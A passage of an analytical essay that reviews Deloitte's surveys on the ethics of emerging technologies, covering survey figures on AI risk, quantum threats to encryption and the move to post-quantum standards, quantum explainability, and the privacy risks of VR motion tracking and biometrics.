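The example supports the idea of common questions and separate rules. Asking about safety and privacy reveals the harm, but preventing it takes knowledge of ledgers. However, blockchain is a favourable case for Deloitte's warning because a ledger need not contain any AI. Self-driving cars and voice assistants do contain AI, so AI rules about biased data apply to them directly, alongside rules for the rest of the machine. Other technologies can also have permanent effects. For instance, a company cannot recall an AI model after people have downloaded copies. Rules for any release that a company cannot undo might be more useful than a separate set for each of Deloitte's seven categories.

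### AI's place in the surveys

AI, listed as "cognitive technologies", is one of the seven categories and has the most developed ethical principles. Mitchell and Ammanath point to a Harvard study that found eight common themes across 36 documents on AI principles, and to a standard on algorithmic bias that the engineering association IEEE was drafting. They suggest that AI may have more such work because it is the most established of the technologies and because respondents considered it the riskiest. The other technologies may still have rules, since cars and aircraft have had safety laws for decades.

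Respondents fear AI more than any other emerging technology and also expect the most from it:

| Respondents who chose cognitive technologies as having | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most potential for serious ethical risk | 41% | 57% | 54% |
| The most potential for social good | 33% | 39% | 46% |

AI led on both questions by a wide margin. Digital reality was second in 2022, at 16% for risk and 14% for social good. The gap between the shares of respondents choosing AI for risk and for social good grew from 8 percentage points to 18 in 2023, after generative AI reached the mass market, and then returned to 8. In Deloitte's press release, Ammanath suggested that wider use may have made respondents more familiar with the technology and more confident in it. The rise in the share choosing AI for social good is large enough to take seriously, although the mix of respondents also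 changed. The fall in the share choosing it for risk, from 57% to 54%, could be due to chance in samples of this size.

The share of respondents who expected the most social good from distributed ledgers fell from 9% in 2022 to 4% in 2024, and the share for digital reality fell from 14% to 9%. Deloitte cites these as examples of how enthusiasm can decline when a technology has few practical uses. But respondents were choosing which technology would do the most good, so any gain for AI had to reduce the combined share of the others. They may think as well of distributed ledgers as they did before, but better of AI.

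Readers can also easily mistake which technologies Deloitte counts as cognitive. Tech Monitor's article on the 2022 survey included robotics and image recognition among the cognitive technologies that 41% considered the riskiest, although Deloitte puts both in other categories. If some respondents made the same mistake, the figures for AI include worries about other technologies.

Generative AI took up much of the later reports. In 2022 Mitchell and Ammanath referred readers to another Deloitte survey for findings on AI, which Deloitte said in the next edition had been "relatively stable" for five years. Chatbots then raised new questions about plagiarism, misinformation and job losses, and Deloitte gave generative AI ten pages in 2023. The AI chapter in the 2024 report was the longest, at twelve pages. The 2023 edition discussed European rules for crypto-assets, virtual worlds and AI, but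 in 2024 the questions about particular laws and orders covered only AI.

The transfer problem exists within AI too. In 2024, 27% of respondents said their company had distinct ethical principles for generative AI, while others said theirs used the same principles for all AI. Deloitte encourages distinct standards, but a company with good rules on privacy and bias may only need to add rules for newer problems, such as invented facts.

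### How many companies have specific principles

In 2022, 87% of respondents said their company had no specific ethical principles for technologies other than AI, or that they were unsure whether it did. The figure was 89% in 2023. These companies may still have had other ethical rules. Only 16% of respondents in 2022 said their company mainly defined ethical standards for its own products and services, and nearly all the rest said it relied on regulations, company culture or general standards of conduct. Deloitte also does not separate companies that use a technology from those that don't, and a company without a quantum computing project has little need for quantum principles.

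The figures for individual technologies are easy to misread because Deloitte changed the group it was describing:

| Companies with principles for | 2022, all respondents | 2023, only companies with technology-specific principles |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive technologies | – | 72% |
| Digital reality | 6% | 48% |
| Ambient experiences | 5% | 45% |
| Distributed ledgers | 4% | 31% |
| Quantum computing | 4% | 29% |
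| Robotics | 4% | 27% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 4% | 24% |

A dash means Deloitte published no figure. The 29% for quantum computing in the 2023 chart cannot be the share of all companies that had principles for it if 89% of respondents knew of no principles for anything except AI. The chart's title is misleading because it refers to "companies surveyed".

Deloitte does not give the size of the smaller group, but its other figures set limits. The lower limit should be 11% of respondents, the share whose companies had principles for a technology other than AI. The upper limit is about 23%, because the 48% of the group with principles for digital reality must fall within that 11% (0.11 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 0.23). The 29% of the group with principles for quantum computing would therefore be between 3% and 7% of all respondents, so there is no sign of a jump from 4% in 2022.

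The 53% who answered "no" or "unsure" in 2024 are not comparable with the 87% and 89% of earlier years. Deloitte called the responses "similar to previous years' surveys", but it had earlier asked about specific principles for technologies other than AI, and in 2024 it asked about ethical standards of any kind for emerging technologies. A company with one general policy for all its technologies would have counted as lacking principles in 2023 and as having standards in 2024.

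## Quantum computing, extended reality and biometrics

Few companies have ethical principles for quantum computing, but in May 2022 Deloitte published an article by Ammanath and Scott Buchholz about its risks. Readers can now compare the article's predictions with more than four years of events.

### How quantum computers threaten encryption

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of both until someone measures them. Describing 50 qubits takes about a quadrillion numbers (2^50), one for every possible string of results. A measurement returns only one string, so the machine cannot try every answer and print the right one. Programmers have to arrange the steps so that wrong answers cancel out and right answers reinforce each other, as waves do. They know how to do this for only some problems.

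One of those problems underlies much of the internet's encryption. In RSA, a widely used system, anyone can encrypt a message with a public key that contains the product of two large prime numbers, but decrypting it requires knowing the primes. Multiplying the primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is extremely hard for an ordinary computer.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum method for factoring large numbers. To factor 15, for example, one can divide the powers of 2 by 15, which leaves remainders of 2, 4, 8 and 1 that then repeat. The pattern is four remainders long, half of four is two, and 2 to the power of two is 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. Larger numbers need one more quick step. An ordinary computer takes far too long to find the length of the pattern for a number with hundreds of digits, but a large enough quantum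 computer could do it quickly.

Encryption protects bank logins, private calls and Wi-Fi networks, as Paoletto explains in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Quantum computers mainly threaten public-key systems such as RSA, which computers use to agree on a secret key and to prove their identity. They are much less of a threat to the encryption that scrambles the messages themselves.

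### What Ammanath and Buchholz warned of

Ammanath and Buchholz sort the risks by whether quantum computing would undo existing protections, worsen existing problems or create new ones. Their main example of a lost protection is encryption. They report that some experts predict hackers or hostile states could break existing encryption within a decade, and add that Bitcoin and Ethereum would be vulnerable too. They put unequal access to quantum computers in the same group, because few individuals or small companies will ever own one, and suggest that governments use grants and subsidies to share the benefits. Unequal access is a reasonable concern, but it does not remove a protection that people have now.

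Ammanath and Buchholz expect quantum computing to worsen existing problems, with faster processing encouraging companies to collect even more personal data and quantum machine learning making decisions harder to explain. They also doubt that talk of a quantum "arms race" suits such an early technology, even though seven countries expected to spend a combined $5 billion on quantum technologies in 2022, and they warn that using the phrase could raise tensions.

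Quantum computing's new risks come from research that it might speed up. Faster gene editing could eliminate diseases but also have unintended effects. New materials could repeat the history of DDT, an insecticide that seemed clearly beneficial until people realised it was devastating bird populations. These risks have less to do with quantum computing itself than with what the research produces. A reviewer of a new pesticide needs to know what it does to birds, whichever kind of computer helped to design it.

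For encryption, they advise companies to become "crypto-agile", meaning able to replace encryption methods quickly. A company begins by listing its data, where it sends the data and which methods protect it. On quantum ethics more generally, they say it is "likely too soon to take direct action". They suggest that leaders instead agree on trigger events, such as a technical advance or a competitor's move, that would signal the need to act or invest more.

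### Encryption since 2022

The advice on crypto-agility has proved sound. When the article came out, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still choosing encryption methods that could resist quantum computers. It published its first three standards in August 2024, all of which run on ordinary computers. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key. ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or released software.

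Ammanath told Shein in 2023 that many capabilities of emerging technologies were "entering testing before governance and regulation can be fully established". Post-quantum encryption is a partial exception, because its standards came out before any publicly known quantum computer could break the methods they replace.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Breaking either standard means solving problems such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position. Both standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure to save time and space. On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a quantum attack, discovered by one of its AI models, that exploits this structure.

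CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, concludes that the attack does not break the standards because of how the required computation grows. If each structured part of a lattice has size n and the number of parts stays fixed, the computation grows roughly as n to the power of log n, much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. However, ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and become stronger by adding parts, which increases the exponent. With n at 256, n to the power of log n is only 2^64, but other terms in the exponent raise the computation needed to attack even the weakest versions far above 2^1000 quantum operations. Earlier attacks need vastly less computation and are already far from practical.

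The panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but it does not know whether the improvements will threaten the standards. It still recommends switching to the standards, because a much smaller quantum computer could break the older systems. It also recommends choosing the highest security level an application can support, combining methods based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that engineers can replace a method quickly. The last recommendation is what Ammanath and Buchholz meant by crypto-agility.

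US officials also want organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards and that organisations should "aggressively accelerate" the transition. The day before, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and two other federal cybersecurity bodies said jointly that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but wanted faster upgrades. Eight technology companies supported the government's guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

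A US executive order has also moved the federal deadline for completing the transition to quantum-resistant encryption from 2035 to 2030, as Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. New national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) identifies for federal agencies and their suppliers the vulnerable older standards and the newer ones that should replace them.

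Ammanath and Buchholz expected the threat to encryption to come from quantum computers, but the warnings of December 2026 followed discoveries by AI models. An inventory of encryption methods helps a company respond to either threat, which is a stronger argument for crypto-agility than any forecast of when a capable quantum computer will arrive.

### When a trigger comes too late

Trigger events are a poor guide to protecting secrets. An attacker can copy encrypted data today, store it, and read it once a capable quantum computer exists. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the resulting deadline as an inequality:

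x + y > z

Here x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years needed to change the encryption, and z is the number of years until a quantum computer can break the current encryption. If x + y is greater than z, the organisation is already late.

The example below is an illustration, not Ammanath's, and all its numbers are assumptions. Changing the encryption takes five years in each case.

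| Data | x | x + y | If z is 12 | If z is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card details | 3 | 8 | 4 years to spare | 1 year late |
| Product designs | 10 | 15 | 3 years late | 8 years late |
| Patients' genetic data | 25 | 30 | 18 years late | 23 years late |

Suppose a hospital holds the genetic data and z is 12. It sends its last records under the old encryption in year 5, and they must stay secret until year 30. An attacker who kept copies could read them from year 12, 18 years too early. Even if the hospital changed its encryption immediately, copies the attacker already had would become readable 13 years too early.

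If the hospital waited for a capable quantum computer to arrive before starting work, z would be zero and the hospital would be 30 years late. The payment company could wait up to four years, but only if its estimate of z is right. Since nobody knows z, a company should also try a pessimistic value.

The inequality applies less directly to digital signatures, because a forger needs the quantum computer at the time of the forgery. A company can therefore replace most signatures at any time before that computer exists. The exceptions include signatures for cars and satellites that will accept signed software updates for decades and may be difficult to change later.

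Ammanath and Buchholz told companies to start preparing for NIST's standards before NIST had finished them, so their advice on encryption does not depend on a trigger. Triggers suit risks such as gene editing better, because a company can begin a review when someone proposes a project.

### The forecast of business use

Ammanath and Buchholz support their claim of growing momentum with a forecast that 25% of Fortune 500 companies would be using quantum computers "in the next three years". Their endnote cites predictions that the market research firm International Data Corporation published on 2 December 2019, so the three years would end in December 2022, seven months after the article appeared. They seem to have repeated the forecast without adjusting its timescale, and a reader in May 2022 would take it to mean by 2025.

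Whether the prediction came true depends on what counts as use. A company that pays for an afternoon of experiments over the internet is using a quantum computer in some sense, but that is far short of routine business use. An executive interviewed for Deloitte's 2023 edition said quantum computing was "still far out from real maturity", with companies just starting to test it in production.

In a later paper on possible futures for the technology, Deloitte says many companies are taking a "wait-and-see approach". It says the best machines have about 50 reliable logical qubits, each built from many error-prone ones, and that large-scale business use would take 200 to 1,000. Neither publication counts Fortune 500 users, but both make it unlikely that a quarter of those companies relied on quantum computers by 2022.

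In the later paper, Deloitte also advises leaders not to wait for the technical turning point, because finding skilled staff and building systems takes years. This is closer to Mosca's reasoning than to the 2022 advice on triggers. But Deloitte has a commercial interest in clients starting early, and a company with no likely use for a quantum computer can reasonably update its encryption and postpone the rest.

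### Data and explanations

The warning about data harvesting assumes that quantum computers will process large volumes of data faster than today's servers. In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (2023), Torsten Hoefler, Thomas Häner and Matthias Troyer argued that moving data in and out of a quantum computer is so slow that the machines will be practical for heavy calculations on small amounts of data rather than large ones. If they are right, quantum computing gives companies little extra reason to collect people's shopping histories.

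Ammanath and Buchholz also call explainability in quantum computing "more of a physics problem than a programming problem". Axios' *Charting an ethical path for quantum computing* had earlier raised a similar worry, comparing the technology to "a black box within a black box".

Quantum physics makes a computation harder to explain. A programmer can pause an ordinary program and print every value in it, but measuring qubits partway through a calculation disturbs them. Physical law also rules out copying an unknown quantum state to examine the copy. Simulating the calculation on an ordinary computer generally becomes impractical as the number of qubits grows.

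However, Ammanath and Buchholz's reason is that quantum models will recognise more complex patterns in more data, which would be a problem for any large model. Researchers have also made progress with methods from ordinary machine learning. In *Explaining Quantum Circuits with Shapley Values* (2023), Raoul Heese and colleagues estimated how much each operation in a quantum circuit contributed to the result by comparing versions with different operations left out. They tried this on real quantum hardware and in simulations.

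In *Opportunities and Limitations of Explaining Quantum Machine Learning* (2024), Elies Gil-Fuster and colleagues compared several explanation methods and proposed two designed for quantum models. Wojciech Samek, one of those colleagues, also led the work that Ammanath and Buchholz cite to show that people can explain ordinary neural networks. The contrast between explainable ordinary models and unexplainable quantum ones is overstated, though the field is young and its methods may not work on large machines. Someone refused a loan mostly wants to know which facts about them mattered, and a bank can investigate that by changing the inputs and seeing whether the answer changes.

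### Extended reality

The practice's reports contain little about extended reality beyond survey figures. In 2022 Mitchell and Ammanath wrote that people could misuse the metaverse, a term for shared virtual worlds, by behaving badly and then returning under new identities to do it again.

Deloitte went into more detail the following year in *The responsible internet imperative*, a paper on trust in AI and "xReality". The paper has no named author, and Ammanath is not among the nine contacts Deloitte lists, the first of whom is Frances Yu, its global leader for the subject. The paper is therefore evidence of the firm's views but not of hers. Deloitte uses "xReality" more broadly than "extended reality", to include blockchain and internet-connected devices.

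In the paper, Deloitte recommends "active and meaningful consent", with documents to ensure that consent continues as a product's features change. It also tells companies to collect only the data a product needs to function. This still allows a headset to collect a lot of data, because it must track its wearer's movements to redraw the scene. A typical headset and its two hand controllers record 18 measurements of position and direction 60 to 144 times a second.

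These measurements are enough to identify people. Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users*, studied recordings of 55,541 people playing Beat Saber, a game in which players slice approaching blocks in time to music. The players had chosen to upload their recordings to a public leaderboard. The researchers summarised how each player's head and hands moved in the second before and the second after each cut. They trained a model on five minutes of movement per person and tested it on separate sessions, almost always from different days.

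| Movement used to identify a player | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 48.45% |
| 10 seconds | 73.20% |
| 1 minute | 92.78% |
| 100 seconds | 94.33% |

A random guess would be right about 0.002% of the time. Movement accounted for 73.9% of the information the model used, and body measurements such as height and arm length accounted for 22.9%. Among players with at least 100 recordings, accuracy was above 99.5%. Nair and colleagues suggest that experienced players develop muscle memory and so move more consistently.

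The study has two main limits. All the data came from one game, in which everyone responds to the same kinds of blocks, so the method may work less well where people move more freely. The model also matched sessions only to players in its training data. It could link a new session to an old one, but identifying the player would still require a name on one of the accounts.

Research on the subject has grown quickly since then. *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a 2026 paper by Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues, reviewed 134 papers on headset motion and privacy, 100 of which had come out since August 2022. It reports that movement can also reveal information about a person's health and demographic characteristics. App developers can receive the data through the headset's software, and other users can record an avatar and estimate the movements of the person behind it, so an attacker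 does not need to hack anything. Changing the avatar does not help, because the new one still moves like its owner.

This makes the framework's privacy principle difficult to apply. Under it, a company that collects movement data to run a game may not use the data to identify players without saying so, but players cannot opt out of motion tracking and still use the headset normally. The principle also does not bind a stranger who records the avatar.

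Companies can still offer a narrower choice. They could process movement data on the headset where possible, delete recordings after each session, send other users less detail, and ask separately before keeping any data for research. Less detail might make avatars look clumsy, and a competitive game may need precise movement data to catch cheats.

Consent is harder to obtain at work, because an employee whose manager requires training in virtual reality cannot freely refuse the tracking. One of Deloitte's examples is Exelon, a US utility that trains staff in a virtual substation to build muscle memory for safety procedures. Deloitte says this has reduced safety incidents. But if Nair and colleagues are right about muscle memory, the same repetition may make employees easier to identify.

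Motion data could also help curb the misuse that Mitchell and Ammanath described, since a company could recognise a banned user behind a new avatar. But the company would have to check everyone else's movements too, and people with good reasons for anonymity would lose it.

### Biometrics

The practice's reports cover biometrics only through brief examples. In 2022 Mitchell and Ammanath mentioned that repressive states had used computer vision to discriminate against certain populations, and that companies could sell personal data from wearable devices to advertisers. They did not set out rules for either. Biometric data needs stricter rules than most personal data because people can't replace their faces after a leak as they can a password.

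Deloitte's 2023 edition uses doorbell cameras to show that technologies can reflect their designers' values. The cameras reflect the assumption that people have a right to see anything that happens around their property, but Deloitte notes that the cameras can also infringe "users' privacy". An ordinary doorbell camera only records video, but it becomes a biometric system when its software matches faces to identities. It often films neighbours and delivery drivers. Like the doxxing victim in the blockchain example, they are not users, so the privacy principle does not cover them.
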